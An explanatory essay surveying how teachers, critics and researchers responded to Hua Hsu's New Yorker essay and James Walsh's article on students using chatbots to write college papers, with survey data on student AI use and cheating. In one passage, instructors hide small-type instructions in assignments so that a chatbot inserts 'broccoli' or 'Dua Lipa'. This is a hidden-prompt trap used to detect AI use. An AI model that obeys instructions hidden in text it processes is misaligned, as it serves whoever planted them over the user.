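# How Educators Received Hua Hsu's Essay on AI and College Writing

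## What did Hsu's essay say, and why was it read alongside Walsh's article?

"What Happens After A.I. Destroys College Writing?" is an essay by the American writer Hua Hsu about college students who use artificial intelligence to do their papers and teachers trying to work out how to respond. *The New Yorker* published it online on June 30, 2025, then in the print issue of July 7 and 14 as "The End of the Essay." Some readers had just read a harsher article on the same subject, "Everyone Is Cheating Their Way Through College," by James D. Walsh, which *New York* magazine had published that May.

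Both writers were concerned above all with the take-home essay, which a student writes outside class, unsupervised. Humanities professors rely on it heavily to judge what students have understood, and many believe that students reach much of that understanding while writing. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, can produce such an essay from a pasted-in question, and so can rivals like Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Teachers have no dependable way to tell whether a chatbot wrote the essay they receive. Yale's teaching center says so on its website, according to *Inside Yale's Quiet Reckoning with AI* (2025), a report in the student magazine The New Journal.

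Hsu assigns these papers himself. He is a professor of literature at Bard College, a small liberal arts college, and has written for *The New Yorker* since 2017. His memoir, *Stay True*, won a Pulitzer Prize. He knows that Bard gives him an unusual view of the problem. Steven Krause, in *Hua Hsu's "New Yorker" Essay on AI is a Good Reading Assignment*, highlights Hsu's remark that a Bard student is more likely to turn in a big paper a year late than to cheat on it. Hsu also told the radio host Brian Lehrer, in WNYC's *What Students Lose When ChatGPT Writes Their Essays*, that he does not teach lectures of 500 to 700 people and can imagine how much of the conversation about AI would get lost in one.

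### Hsu's argument

The essay begins with two New York University students whom Hsu calls Alex and Eugene. They use AI all the time, for essays, emails and application materials. Both are interested in business and accounting. Hsu describes Alex as a fairly artistic kid who had probably once hoped to make art but had decided that his art history class did not interest him. Hsu told Lehrer that Claude and ChatGPT did perhaps 90 percent of Alex's work in the class, and that Alex admitted retaining very little. Longreads, a site that recommends long magazine articles, quoted Eugene's view of his friend's art history paper in its notice of the essay: "It's cheating, but I don't think it's, like, cheating." Eugene reasoned that Alex was getting through a requirement, not training to be a literary scholar.

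Michael Leddy's (2025) blog post *AI and college writing* singles out a more awkward case. A student had Claude produce two papers and then told Hsu, laughing, "I couldn't tell you the thesis for either paper." The papers earned an A-minus and a B-plus. The grades are as troubling as the admission, because whoever marked the papers rewarded work that the student could not have summarized. Alex and Eugene can fairly conclude from results like these that skipping the thinking will not hurt their transcripts.

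Many of the students Hsu met used AI in milder ways. Krause, who teaches first-year writing, sees some plain cheating in the interviews, but also a good deal that isn't cheating, or probably isn't. One student used AI more or less as a search engine, and others used it to study, in ways Krause teaches in class. Hsu does not scold even the heavy users. He calls students "resourceful," not "lazy or passive," in a passage that the historian Claire Potter quotes in *What If AI Isn't Cheating?* They combine several AI tools to produce a piece of writing, which takes some ingenuity. On the radio, he declined to say that they were lazier than he had been at their age. He remembered plenty of college work that he hadn't wanted to do and that yielded no magic.

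He thinks students' feelings about the work they hand in have changed. He asked undergraduates how they would react if a ChatGPT paper got a lower grade than they thought it deserved. Many seemed less attached to their papers than he had been to his, and he came away thinking that they see themselves as project managers or collaborators. He attributes this partly to their earlier schooling. He told Lehrer that adults now test children relentlessly, and many of his interviewees had been surprised to find that they finally had room for deep thought at college. Middle school and high school had been about getting the marks to get in, and students who have spent years working that way have an obvious use for a chatbot.

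Hsu thinks "plagiarism" doesn't quite describe using ChatGPT to write papers. Plagiarism used to mean paying someone for a paper or pasting in another person's text, but with ChatGPT there is often no original that the student copied. A 25-year-old who grew up with Google and the writing assistant Grammarly may see ChatGPT as another tool of the same kind. Hsu still considers the practice considerably dishonest, and he says the students also feel some "moral friction," though not enough to stop them.

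Hsu worries most about losing the learning that nobody plans. A student who has to write about a book they did not choose may become interested in it while struggling with the assignment. He told Lehrer that there used to be the potential to "almost accidentally" learn something while doing something difficult. In the essay, he goes further, arguing that education in the humanities depends on a belief that an obscure remark in class may stay with a student and become meaningful years later. Hsu differs here from Alex, who thinks he can tell which of his courses matter and use Claude for the rest. If Hsu is right, nobody can tell beforehand, because the courses that turn out to matter often look like requirements at the time. He writes that AI lets anyone feel like an expert, but "it is risk, doubt, and failure that make us human."

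Hsu presents the opposing view fairly. Students invariably described ChatGPT to him as one more tool, while people over forty talked about its effects and repeatedly compared it to satellite navigation. London's cabdrivers, who memorize the city's streets, developed an enlarged region of the brain that handles memory and spatial awareness, but Hsu concedes that most people would still choose a faster trip over a better memory. He asks what we are willing to give up for efficiency, and whether students with AI might simply be reaching their destinations sooner. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself.

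Hsu answers the navigation comparison by pointing to how much people write. In the passage that Bard College's *Hua Hsu in the New Yorker* reproduces, he grants that the midterm paper may seem a quaint concern beside AI's effects on jobs and the environment. But he doubts that writing has ever mattered so much to the average person, given all the emails, texts, posts and customer-service chats, and he adds, "The way we write shapes our thinking." Drivers who forget the streets can still get across town, but if Hsu is right, people who stop composing their own sentences lose something they need for thinking. Much of the essay depends on this claim, which he asserts more than he proves.

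Some of the professors Hsu interviewed have gone back to handwriting. This usually means exams in blue books, the thin booklets American students write in, or other supervised writing by hand. Siva Vaidhyanathan, who teaches media studies at the University of Virginia, went further: "Maybe we go all the way back to 450 B.C." Dan Melzer, who directs first-year writing at the University of California, Davis, instead favors process teaching, in which an instructor teaches and assesses the planning, drafts and revisions as well as the finished paper. Krause says nearly everyone in the field of college writing has recommended this for the last fifty years. Last Week's New Yorker Review (2025), a reader's newsletter about the magazine, lists other changes that Hsu discusses, including oral exams and less attention to grades and to the standard essay form. KQED's *What A.I. Means for College Writing*,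 the announcement for Hsu's appearance on a California radio program, mentioned professors who were rethinking their teaching to include AI from the start.

Hsu considers several possible fixes, among them dropping core requirements, rethinking the grade point average and teaching students to be skeptical of AI, and concludes that none could undo what he calls the "preconditions of American youth." Professors can redesign their classrooms, he writes in a passage Potter quotes, but "there is only so much we control." On WNYC he considered why colleges should force an English class on Alex if he sees no need for a well-rounded education. Several people had suggested to Hsu that colleges rethink their requirements. He called abolishing them a somewhat extreme position and thought it would make college more aggressively vocational than it already is. One might add that it would also remove classes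 in which a student like Alex could learn something by accident.

Hsu told Lehrer that many colleges had been looking for rules that would make AI go away only a year earlier, and were now signing partnerships with the companies that sell it, which left students in a strange position. At the end of the essay, he guesses that institutions driven by profit will embrace the technology whatever their teachers think. Last Week's New Yorker Review describes this ending as landing "somewhere cloudier" than the hopeful version of the story, which seems right. Hsu also asks, without answering, whether AI might be here to revolutionize education rather than destroy it.

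### Walsh's article

Walsh is a features writer for Intelligencer, *New York*'s news site. He spent months talking to students and professors, according to the introduction to his appearance on The Gray Area, a Vox podcast. One of his subjects is Chungin "Roy" Lee, a computer science major at Columbia University, whose story takes up much of the summary in Slashdot's *Is Everyone Using AI to Cheat Their Way Through College?*. Lee used ChatGPT to help write the essay that got him into Columbia, then used AI to cheat on nearly every assignment. He estimated that AI wrote 80 percent of each essay he turned in, before he added "20 percent of my humanity." When Walsh asked why anyone would go to such trouble to get into an Ivy League university and then skip the learning, Lee said it was the best place to meet a co-founder and a wife.

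Lee did meet a co-founder, and the two built a tool for cheating in remote coding interviews. Lee posted a video of himself using it to win an internship at Amazon, which he then turned down. Columbia put him on disciplinary probation for the software, not his coursework. By the end of the article, the two have raised $5.3 million for another app, aimed at campus assignments, tests and graduate admissions exams.

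Wendy, a first-year student at what Walsh calls a top university, is a more troubling case because she would like to be doing the work. On the morning an essay was due, she pasted her professor's question into ChatGPT and had it give her a thesis, topic sentences and bullet points. She then wrote the sentences herself, handed in five pages at 10:17, slightly late, and got a good grade. Bilger's *As AI Replaces Learning, Concerns Grow* reports that the subject was critical pedagogy, Paulo Freire's educational philosophy, and that her first line asked how far schooling hinders students' ability to think critically. In the passage Longreads excerpts, Wendy says that she likes writing and finds beauty in planning an essay, but she would rather have the grade. She told Walsh that with ChatGPT, "You just don't really have to think that much."

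Wendy's case shows how much the ordinary idea of cheating leaves out. She wrote the words on the page herself, but Walsh told Deseret News in December 2025 that she had outsourced the thinking. He said many students had persuaded themselves that borrowing a topic sentence isn't cheating if they build the essay on it themselves. He had often heard AI compared to calculators, and students told him that they would have this tool for the rest of their lives and might as well get good at it now.

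The instructors in Walsh's article are mostly overwhelmed. Brian Patrick Green, who studies the ethics of technology at Santa Clara University, stopped assigning essays as soon as he had tried ChatGPT. According to the excerpt in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Everyone Is Cheating Their Way Through College*, less than three months later he assigned a personal reflection on the reading, thinking nobody would fake one, but a student in a course on ethics and artificial intelligence did. A teaching assistant who had to grade a decent essay clearly written by a machine and a nearly unreadable one clearly written by a student could not see how to treat the two fairly, and eventually left teaching. Other instructors tried to catch students using chatbots by hiding instructions in small type in the assignment, telling the chatbot to mention broccoli or the singer Dua Lipa.

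Walsh told Deseret News that all this had turned teachers into something like "cops," and he did not think policing would work. AI detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a text, are unreliable. One he tried rated the Book of Genesis as far more machine-like than an essay he knew was AI-generated.

Walsh's article claims that ChatGPT has "unraveled the entire academic project." When the *Deseret* interviewer, Jane Clayson Johnson, asked what he meant, Walsh gave a milder explanation. He said cheating had become so easy that professors had to ask why they assigned the work, and that a professor who asks that soon wonders why anyone is in the room. On this reading, ChatGPT undermined the justification for the assignments. Walsh has larger fears, that graduates will be unable to think critically and that diplomas will lose their value, but he acknowledged that researchers had not yet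 produced much evidence on how AI changes the way people think. He also writes that high costs and a winner-takes-all economy had made college feel transactional long before ChatGPT arrived.

### Why readers put the two together

Longreads explicitly connected the two pieces, recommending Hsu's essay to readers who had followed its recent recommendations of Walsh's article and "Teachers Are Not OK," from the technology news site 404 Media. In the 404 Media article, one teacher said AI had "absolutely blown up" what they try to do in class. The recommender, who had called Walsh's article "a bleak read," found the same despair and helplessness in Hsu's essay, and also credited Hsu with seeing today's students as guinea pigs, raised in a society that has pushed them to optimize everything.

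The pairing is easy to understand because the pieces appeared within two months of each other and both describe students who get good grades for papers they did not think through. Both writers also say the trouble began before ChatGPT. The wording overlaps too. Green told Walsh that AI was "short-circuiting the learning process," and Hsu used nearly the same words to Lehrer about the process of college. Lee's complaint that Columbia punished him for his AI software while it had a partnership with OpenAI is a brazen version of Hsu's remark about the strange position of students.

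Hsu's essay and Walsh's article both draw on interviews, which can show how a student uses a chatbot and what the student says to justify it, but not how many students do the same. Hsu conceded on WNYC that he knew of no firm statistics, though everyone seemed to be using AI in some capacity. Walsh offers more numbers, including an early survey of ChatGPT use for homework. He also went through universities' reports of honor code violations, but a surge of cheating during the pandemic made the figures hard to interpret. Lee told Walsh that he didn't know a single Columbia student who wasn't cheating with AI, but Lee was selling cheating software, so his claim probably deserves less weight.

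Hsu's essay is calmer in tone than Walsh's article. Sean Illing, who hosts The Gray Area, called Walsh's article the most unsettling thing he had read about AI and higher education, whereas Last Week's New Yorker Review observed that Hsu "avoids alarmism meticulously," though Hsu told Lehrer that some of the panic was justified. Walsh treats AI primarily as a cheating tool, the greatest that campuses have ever faced, and he hears students' explanations as rationalizations. He still shows students some sympathy. Wendy comes across as someone caught in a race, and he said that after publication many students wrote to thank him because their classmates' cheating frustrated them. Hsu starts with the earlier schooling that made the shortcut look sensible, and he liked Alex and Eugene enough to be amused by how people reacted to them.

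The headlines probably shaped how people took both pieces as much as the contents did. Walsh's includes the word "everyone." The New Journal quoted it in October 2025 and replied that the reality at Yale was "much more complicated," based on interviews with 14 students, 16 professors and six administrators. Walsh's article may have had a softer title in print, "Who Wouldn't Cheat?", but the only source for this is a set of study notes, Knowt's *Notes on 'Who Wouldn't Cheat?'*, which cite a library database and give the date as May 5. Hsu's online title includes "destroys," though the subtitle also refers to a chance to reconsider what higher education is for.

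Krause (2025) writes in *Hua Hsu, "The End of the Essay"*, a note for his course on writing and AI, that he was ready to hate the essay when he saw that online title, but he ended up planning to assign it. He thinks neither of its titles fits, because Hsu never predicts that college writing will end. He adds that Hsu argues neither for nor against the technology, but suggests that higher education needs to reform because of it. Krause proposed the headline "AI is Changing and Complicating College Writing and Learning Itself," though he admitted nobody would click on it.

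## What did teachers find right in the essay, and what did they find missing?

Few teachers answered Hsu publicly and by name. Those who did mostly teach writing, literature or other humanities, so there is little evidence of what teachers of accounting or business, the subjects that interested Alex and Eugene, thought of the essay.

### Krause and "the AI talk"

Krause, who teaches at Eastern Michigan University, gave the fullest response. He overcame his dislike of the online title because Hsu described the anxieties of students and teachers without portraying students as constant cheaters or teachers as hopelessly out of touch. He also thought the essay showed a broader problem, that education emphasizes technology at the expense of learning anything.

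Krause wanted to use the essay to start what he calls "the AI talk," by analogy with the talk about sex, which may embarrass everyone but which somebody has to begin. For a couple of years he had been asking his students how many of their other professors had said anything about AI. More than half said their professors had never mentioned it. A few were using it in their courses, and a few had professors who forbade it. When he asked this last group whether those professors could tell if students used it, they generally shrugged. This was an informal poll of his own classes, but it suggests that many students may be guessing at the rules, a problem that stories about cheating tend to leave out.

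In *Sad Professors*, a 2026 blog post, Krause called silence about AI the best way to encourage cheating, though he has some sympathy for the professors who keep silent. Most, he says, don't feel they know enough about AI, don't want to look like idiots, and find the subject scary. Others think it is enough to tell students not to use it. Krause tells his own students that they are cheating if they paste in AI output and say they wrote it. He also thinks teachers should explain that relying too heavily on AI defeats the point of taking a class and generally doesn't work very well. Hsu's essay suits this discussion, presumably because students can talk about Alex's habits without confessing their own.

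Besides the misleading headlines, Krause's only complaint was that Hsu mentions various studies without citing them. Magazines seldom print citations, but without them a reader who wants firmer evidence than interviews has to find the studies independently. Krause thought he might assign his students to track them down.

Krause put the essay on the public reading list for his course "Writing, Rhetoric, and AI," where it was still listed in winter 2026. That term he assigned it in all three of his classes, including two sections of first-year writing, and read it differently. In a post called "What Happens After AI Destroys Gen Ed?", he now had doubts about Alex, a student in the essay who uses AI for almost everything and apparently never gets caught. Krause had never caught a student like that. He called Alex a "unicorn" and wondered whether Hsu had taken some creative license or combined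 several people into one.

Krause offers no evidence for this, and on WNYC Hsu spoke of Alex and Eugene as two people he had met and found charming. Krause's doubt also rests largely on the cheaters he has caught, who are likely to be the clumsy ones. He concedes that he may have taught students like Alex without knowing it. A literature teacher in Quebec's junior college system had no trouble believing in Alex. In The Walrus' *I Thought My Colleague Was a Traitor*, the teacher describes Hsu as shadowing an undergraduate who "systematically forges his coursework," which is much harsher than how Hsu talks about him. The teacher has gone back to older methods, including more reading quizzes.

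On his second reading, Krause also noticed that most of the students Hsu interviewed chose where to cheat. They usually didn't do it in their majors, but used AI in courses they saw only as requirements to get through. At an American college, these are often general education courses, which students must take outside their main subject. Krause has seen the same pattern in his own teaching, where at least 90 percent of the AI cheating for which he failed students or made them redo work happened in first-year composition. The comparison is imperfect, because his advanced students have mostly chosen to study English and might be expected to want to write.

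Krause admits that he might use AI too. He never had to take a math class in college, and if he now had to pass something like pre-calculus or fail out, he would take the risk. He asks whether it is ethical for universities to put students deep into debt for busywork that a machine could do. Hsu writes that students today view college as consumers in ways that would not have occurred to him at their age. Krause thinks students have always viewed it that way to some extent, and that higher costs have made it worse.

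Krause wants to improve the required courses. He calls for small classes, assignments that value research and reflection, and scrutiny of any course that someone could pass without really being a student in it. Hsu hopes that a class a student never wanted may turn out to matter years later. Krause has the more practical aim of making the class seem worth taking at the time, though he says he can't begin to imagine the whole solution.

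### The question of purpose

Leddy shared Hsu's worry about students who hand over their thinking, but the essay disappointed him. Its subtitle called the demise of the English paper an opportunity to reexamine the purpose of higher education, but he found many anecdotes and little reexamination. This criticism is a little harsh, since Hsu does consider some reforms, but it is mostly fair because he dismisses them so quickly. Potter similarly complained that people were talking about cheating when they should have been talking about the role of writing. Leddy also questioned the contrast between professors who have returned to handwriting and those who teach writing as a process, since professors have always been able to do both.

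Leddy objected mainly to the passage on satellite navigation, which suggests that AI might speed up learning. He replied that a student who has AI generate an outline or an essay speeds up only "the creation of a product to turn in for a grade." He added that a student who lets AI do the thinking may also end up somewhere unexpected and not recognize the place. His example was the student who got good grades for two papers without knowing the thesis of either.

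He borrowed a comparison from the writer Ted Chiang, who likened using ChatGPT for assignments to bringing a forklift into the weight room. A listener texted WNYC with almost the same image, adding that the weights don't need lifting. This shows what is wrong with the navigation comparison. Drivers want to get across town and hardly care about the route. Nobody needs another undergraduate paper on Shakespeare, so a student who learns nothing by writing one gains only the grade. This answers Hsu's question well when AI produces the work, but it doesn't settle the matter for students who use AI to search or study, some of whom may well be learning faster.

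Another listener's text doesn't fit the comparison well. The listener has dysgraphia, a disability that affects writing, and had lost marks for grammar through two degrees. Using AI during a second master's let them show knowledge they already had. When a professor wants to find out what a student knows about a subject, writing may be an obstacle rather than the exercise. A teacher whose letter appeared in The New Yorker's *Letters from Our Readers*, probably in reply to Hsu, encourages students to use AI as long as they don't copy sentences or paragraphs. The teacher finds that AI often emphasizes different things than they do, and that some of the best answers combine its output with ideas from class. The teacher has also noticed better writing, though Leddy could fairly ask whether the students have become better writers or are only turning in better papers.

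Rafiq, a high school teacher in Brooklyn, raised the question Leddy found missing from the essay when he called WNYC to ask what colleges are assessing and what they are for. He said that if college exists to make people better thinkers, then acquiring information doesn't really matter, and information is all that AI provides. He wanted colleges, and therefore high schools, to design courses around thinking and analysis. His argument is weak in its description of AI, because chatbots also supply analysis, which is why the take-home essay is in trouble. A teacher who asks for more analysis in a paper written at home may get more of it from ChatGPT.

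Rafiq got Hsu to say that education is there "to produce people," adults who understand their role in a community, and not necessarily to produce a workforce. Rafiq preferred to talk about preparing students for humanity, and said schools were not really built for that yet. Neither described an assignment that would do this.

Sarah, a recent graduate from Morris County, called to complain about professors. She had earned her first degree in the 2000s and had just finished a second, doing all the work herself. In the last weeks of the program, she realized that many of her professors were grading her papers with AI. The AI feedback on one paper marked a deliberate juxtaposition as a disjointed phrase. She sometimes had 50 or more assignments a week, and now believed that nobody had read most of them. By then she just wanted to graduate, so she never confronted her professors, and their side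 of the story is missing.

Hsu told Sarah that he and other educators had discussed when they might use AI to grade papers. His former colleague Barry Lam, a philosopher in California, warns students that he will do so if enough of them seem to be using AI. Hsu called this a playful threat, but it had apparently come true for Sarah, even though she was doing the work. Leddy's phrase about a product turned in for a grade could describe her professors' conduct as well as Alex's. Students also have less reason to write a paper if they suspect that no one will read it.

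### An essay that AI could not write

Arne De Boever, a critic who works at an arts college, later extended the complaint about empty writing to scholars in *The Essay vs. AI*, published in the online journal of *boundary 2* on May 1, 2026. He cites Hsu only once, for the observation that students are outsourcing the traditional term essay to AI. De Boever writes that he has been reading more and more papers that at first seem in order, with a claim, sources, quotations and evidence, but the evidence doesn't add up and the papers have no voice.

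De Boever also criticizes his own profession. He writes that scholarly articles about any one contemporary American novel are composed in the same ways, often use the same evidence, and are approved by reviewers who have written similar articles themselves. He considers such work only one step removed from what AI produces. He wants critics to write essays in an older sense of the word, which comes from the French for "to try." Following the philosopher Theodor Adorno, he values the form because it lets writers play and risk being wrong. Hsu valued risk and doubt for much the same reason.

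He also claims, in a version of his position that he admits may be naïve, that AI will never be able to write an essay. But he defines the essay as a form of human intelligence that always goes beyond what AI can achieve, so the claim is true by definition and doesn't help a teacher with a pile of term papers. His account of formulaic scholarship is more useful, because it suggests that some professors have been teaching students to write the kind of prose chatbots imitate most easily.

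### The wider mood among teachers

Two other pieces from the summer of 2025 give a sense of how teachers felt, but neither is a response to Hsu. Robert Watson (2025) of UCLA published *Why people – especially students – should fire their AI ghostwriters* on June 26, four days before Hsu's essay appeared. He reported that his colleagues had discussed Walsh's article widely that spring. Most of the professors he spoke with were horrified by how often students let AI write their papers, while others had joined their students in asking, "Why not?"

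Watson's answer draws on a rule that 17th-century scholars used when two copies of an old text differed. They preferred the stranger word, because a copyist was more likely to replace a surprising word with a predictable one than the reverse. Watson warns against letting an easy, commonsense choice erase a more interesting one. This gives some support to Hsu's claim that the way we write shapes our thinking, since a student who accepts a predictable sentence may lose the odd idea that a stranger sentence would have expressed.

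The other piece, Times Higher Education's *Have chatbots killed the student essay?* (2025), is a July 7 forum of three academics that never mentions Hsu. Mark Shanahan, who teaches politics at the University of Surrey in England, wrote that for the first time in his 15 years in academia, students had clearly used generative AI in most of the essays in some areas. Earlier in the year, his department had pulled about 40 of roughly 900 pieces of work for academic misconduct, most of them for obvious AI use. In the final round, more than half of his foundation students had used AI for sources and case studies, and many had also used it for the writing. About 25 percent of students got very low marks.

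These figures are more specific than anything Hsu offered, but they cover one teacher's courses and depend heavily on his sense of which prose didn't sound like anyone he had met in class. Foundation students also arrive with lower grades and less experience of university work. When Shanahan talked to them afterward, some admitted that they had wanted to get words on a page as quickly as possible. Others had so little confidence that they assumed ChatGPT would do better. Their lack of confidence is a sadder reason than Alex's, and telling them that they are wasting an education probably won't help much.

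The forum's other contributors agreed that a submitted essay no longer shows what a student has learned. Alan Greene, who teaches law at Birmingham, gave an essay by ChatGPT an unremarkable 2:1, the second-highest class of British degree mark. He could find signs of AI in students' work but no proof of misconduct, and he reluctantly recommended in-person exams. He had hated exams as a student, and had only discovered that he liked research through a rare course with assessed essays. Joseph Moxley, an English professor at the University of South Florida, wanted more emphasis on writing, with students using AI to extend their own thinking and explaining their decisions to a teacher.

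Shanahan wrote that the point of an essay assignment is to let academics see how students find material and put their thoughts together. One commenter below the forum called this part of the problem and asked whether the goal was to measure students or to make them engage with the subject. That commenter had written many essays at university that received comments but no grades. Without grades, students would have less reason to hand in an AI-written essay, though some would also have less reason to write one themselves.

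## Was the alarm a moral panic?

A moral panic is public alarm out of proportion to the harm that set it off. On WNYC, Brian Lehrer asked Hsu much the same thing, whether people perceived a worse problem than students actually had. Writers who call the alarm about AI cheating a panic can mean different things. Some think fewer students cheat than reporters suggest. Others think students cheat about as much as they did before ChatGPT. Others accept that cheating is common but consider it the wrong thing to discuss. Evidence for one of these views often doesn't support the others. For example, if every student cheated in 2015 and every student cheats now, cheating hasn't increased, but reporters are right that it is widespread.

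Most of these writers were answering Walsh or the press in general, and no critic seems to have called Hsu's essay a moral panic. Lehrer came closest when he interviewed Hsu, but he was asking about students, not accusing him. Hsu recalls in the essay that ChatGPT caused an "even greater panic" among educators than at Google, whose managers had declared a "code red."

### Do fewer students cheat than the headlines suggest?

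Annette Vee, who teaches at the University of Pittsburgh, disputes Walsh's headline in her newsletter post *Are students really cheating their way through college?*, which begins "No." She doesn't name Walsh, but she complains of a "hyperbolic clickbaity article" about how all students are cheating. She has talked to her own students, run focus groups at Pitt and surveyed students there since December 2022. For a separate article, she analyzed ten sources of data on students' use of AI and found the results messy. She says some students cheat, as some always did, while others are so afraid of being suspected that they record themselves working or avoid AI altogether. Most are in between, experimenting with the tools and justifying what they do with reasons "both legit and sus."

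This is a good reply to the word "everyone." Vee's post shows that students differ, but it gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how many cheat. Her middle group, with its mix of good and doubtful excuses, also sounds a lot like the students Hsu interviewed.

In *The AI cheating panic is loud*, an OpenAI newsletter post, a student makes a similar complaint about the press. The student interviewed more than 50 others at Cal Poly, a public university in California, and thinks headlines have turned ChatGPT into "a shortcut machine for cheaters." OpenAI has an obvious interest in publishing that view.

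Vee objects to "journalistic anecdata," or anecdotes that pass for data, but Walsh's article is most vulnerable where it uses a survey. Walsh wrote that nearly 90 percent of 1,000 college students had used ChatGPT to help with homework by January 2023, two months after its release. The number almost certainly comes from Study.com, an online study and test-prep program. According to Futurism, 89 percent of the students in that survey had used ChatGPT on homework, 48 percent on an at-home test or quiz, and over 50 percent to write an essay. Only 22 percent had asked it for an outline, which is odd if more than twice as many had it write the whole essay. Futurism wondered about the survey's method because the numbers were so high. Study.com described its respondents only as students over 18, and "used on homework" could mean anything from asking for an explanation to handing in the answer.

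Another survey from the same winter casts further doubt on Walsh's figure. For BestColleges' *Half of College Students Say Using AI on Schoolwork Is Cheating*, a polling firm questioned 1,000 enrolled students in March 2023. Iowa State Daily's *ChatGPT shakes up higher education* reports that 43 percent had used ChatGPT or something similar, and 22 percent had used it for assignments. Nam's (2023) *56% of College Students Have Used AI on Assignments or Exams* reports that BestColleges put the second figure at 56 percent by that November. Walsh's number was probably far too high for January 2023, though later surveys have found rates close to it.

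Walsh's other main figure has a much better source. When Jane Clayson Johnson interviewed him for Deseret News, she recalled from his article that professors had failed to flag AI-generated work 97 percent of the time, and he agreed. The figure comes from an experiment at the University of Reading, in England, in the summer of 2023. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*. They had the university set up 33 fake student accounts and used them to submit exam answers by GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, in five psychology modules. The markers were academics and trained PhD students who did not know about the test.

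The markers raised concerns about 4 of the 63 AI submissions and mentioned AI in only 2 of those cases. So they raised no concerns about 94 percent of the submissions, and none that mentioned AI about 97 percent. Walsh's number is right if only concerns that mentioned AI count, but slightly too high if all concerns do. The AI submissions also got better marks than the students' work, by about half a grade boundary on average. They did worse only in a final-year module, which had just three AI submissions.

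Students took these timed exams at home, so the study didn't test papers written over several weeks. Although 46 of the 63 submissions consisted of short answers, the result should still worry anyone who assigns essays, because the markers caught none of the 17 AI essays. Scarfe and colleagues submitted GPT-4's answers almost unaltered, and they expect students who cheat to be harder to catch. The study measured how often markers miss AI work. Scarfe and colleagues say they have no way to estimate how often students submit it, though they suspect AI use was widespread. Their result mainly means that a college with few misconduct cases can't conclude that few of its students cheat.

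Software did not solve the problem either. Scarfe and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew its AI detector, which recognized only 26 percent of AI-written text. Turnitin, whose software checks student work, first claimed to detect 97 percent of such text, then found that results in real use differed from those in its lab.

Many surveys of students count any use of AI, whether a student asks a chatbot to explain a theorem or submits an essay it wrote. The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI* reports on a survey of 1,054 full-time undergraduates by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, in December 2025. It found that 95 percent used AI in at least one form, up from 66 percent in 2024. In the United States, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation found that 57 percent of undergraduates use AI every week. An American survey that USC Today describes is more relevant because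 it asked 1,000 students what kind of help they want. Most used AI more to get quick answers with little effort than to understand the material, but that doesn't mean they handed in the answers as their own.

The largest study of cheating itself appeared in *Science* in May 2026. Igor Chirikov, of the University of California, Berkeley, and his co-authors used responses from more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities. About two-thirds used generative AI, and at least 9 percent of those users, or roughly 6 percent of all respondents, reported cheating with it. The share was 26 percent among daily users and 7 percent among monthly users. Chirikov doesn't know whether using AI often leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use it more.

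This looks like the best evidence that the headlines exaggerated, but the students answered in the spring of 2024, and Chirikov told Maya L. Kapoor, who interviewed him for the university, that the survey already felt like it came "from a past life." He also called the numbers conservative. The researchers used an indirect method that made it easier for students to be honest, but students still had to recognize that they had broken the rules. If Krause is right that many professors never mention AI, some students can't have known. More students cheated outside science and engineering, but Times Higher Education has pointed out that such differences may only reflect which subjects use multiple-choice tests and which ask students to produce their own work.

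A newer survey separates the uses of AI more carefully. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, surveyed 1,003 students at four-year colleges around the country, along with a separate group at Dartmouth College, where both researchers work. They did this between June and September 2026 and asked students about their peers as well as themselves. Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, reported these results for the national group:

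| Use of AI | Say they do it | Say their peers do it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarizing assigned readings | 39% | 60% |
| Outlining papers or projects | 35% | 50% |
| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% |
| Solving problem sets without taking time to understand the answer | 11% | 49% |
| Pasting AI text into assignments with little editing or reflection | 8% | 50% |

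Students' reports of their own AI use seem to match their reports of their peers' use when the use is harmless, but not when it is embarrassing. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon think this is partly because students won't admit to cheating but will say that others do it. Students may also overestimate how often their peers cheat, or report the worst thing they have seen anyone do. The researchers can't rule that out, but they note that the two columns match well for other uses. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because students are unlikely to gossip about harmless uses such as having a concept explained. The 50 percent in the last row does not mean that half of students paste in AI text, since many students could be describing the same classmate.

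The 8 percent figure leaves out many of the people who alarmed readers. Roy Lee added his own 20 percent of humanity to each essay, so he might truthfully have denied pasting in text with little editing. Wendy wrote her own sentences and belongs with the 35 percent who get outlines from AI. Whitford notes that only 4 percent of the national group were studying the arts or humanities, but this may matter less than it seems, since Hsu's students mostly cheated outside their majors.

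Walsh's "everyone" is far from true under the narrowest definition. It is still wrong if the definition includes handing over the planning of a paper, but the number is then large enough to worry a teacher. Students are worried too. In Dartmouth (2026), the college's summary of the survey, many say take-home work now feels unfair, and 92 percent of the Dartmouth undergraduates agreed that AI harms writing.

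### Did students cheat just as much before ChatGPT?

Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford, argued in Vox in September 2025 that the story of an AI cheating epidemic is far from complete. His main claim is that, on early evidence, AI has changed how students cheat but "not necessarily the amount." His article, *What the panic about kids using AI to cheat gets wrong* (2025), is about press coverage in general. It mentions *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* and presents Walsh's article as typical, but does not mention Hsu.

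He relies partly on the work of Don McCabe, a business professor at Rutgers who surveyed students anonymously in the 1990s and 2000s. McCabe asked how often students had done particular things, such as using an electronic device to find information during a test, instead of whether they had cheated, and got much higher numbers. In one study from the 1990s, up to 96 percent of business majors reported some cheating behavior. More recent work by McCabe's group, up to 2020, found rates above 60 percent among college students, and several studies of high schools in the 2010s found rates above 80 percent. VOA's *How Many College Students Admit to Cheating?* cites a similar result from 2015, when 68 percent of more than 71,000 students admitted to cheating at least once.

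Victor Lee and his colleague Denise Pope had already told Stanford in 2023 that chatbots had not made cheating more frequent so far. Pope added that kids in their focus groups wondered why they couldn't get the kind of help from ChatGPT that a parent or tutor would give. Evidence from 2023 is a weak guide to students in 2026, and in Vox, Lee leaves open whether AI will increase cheating.

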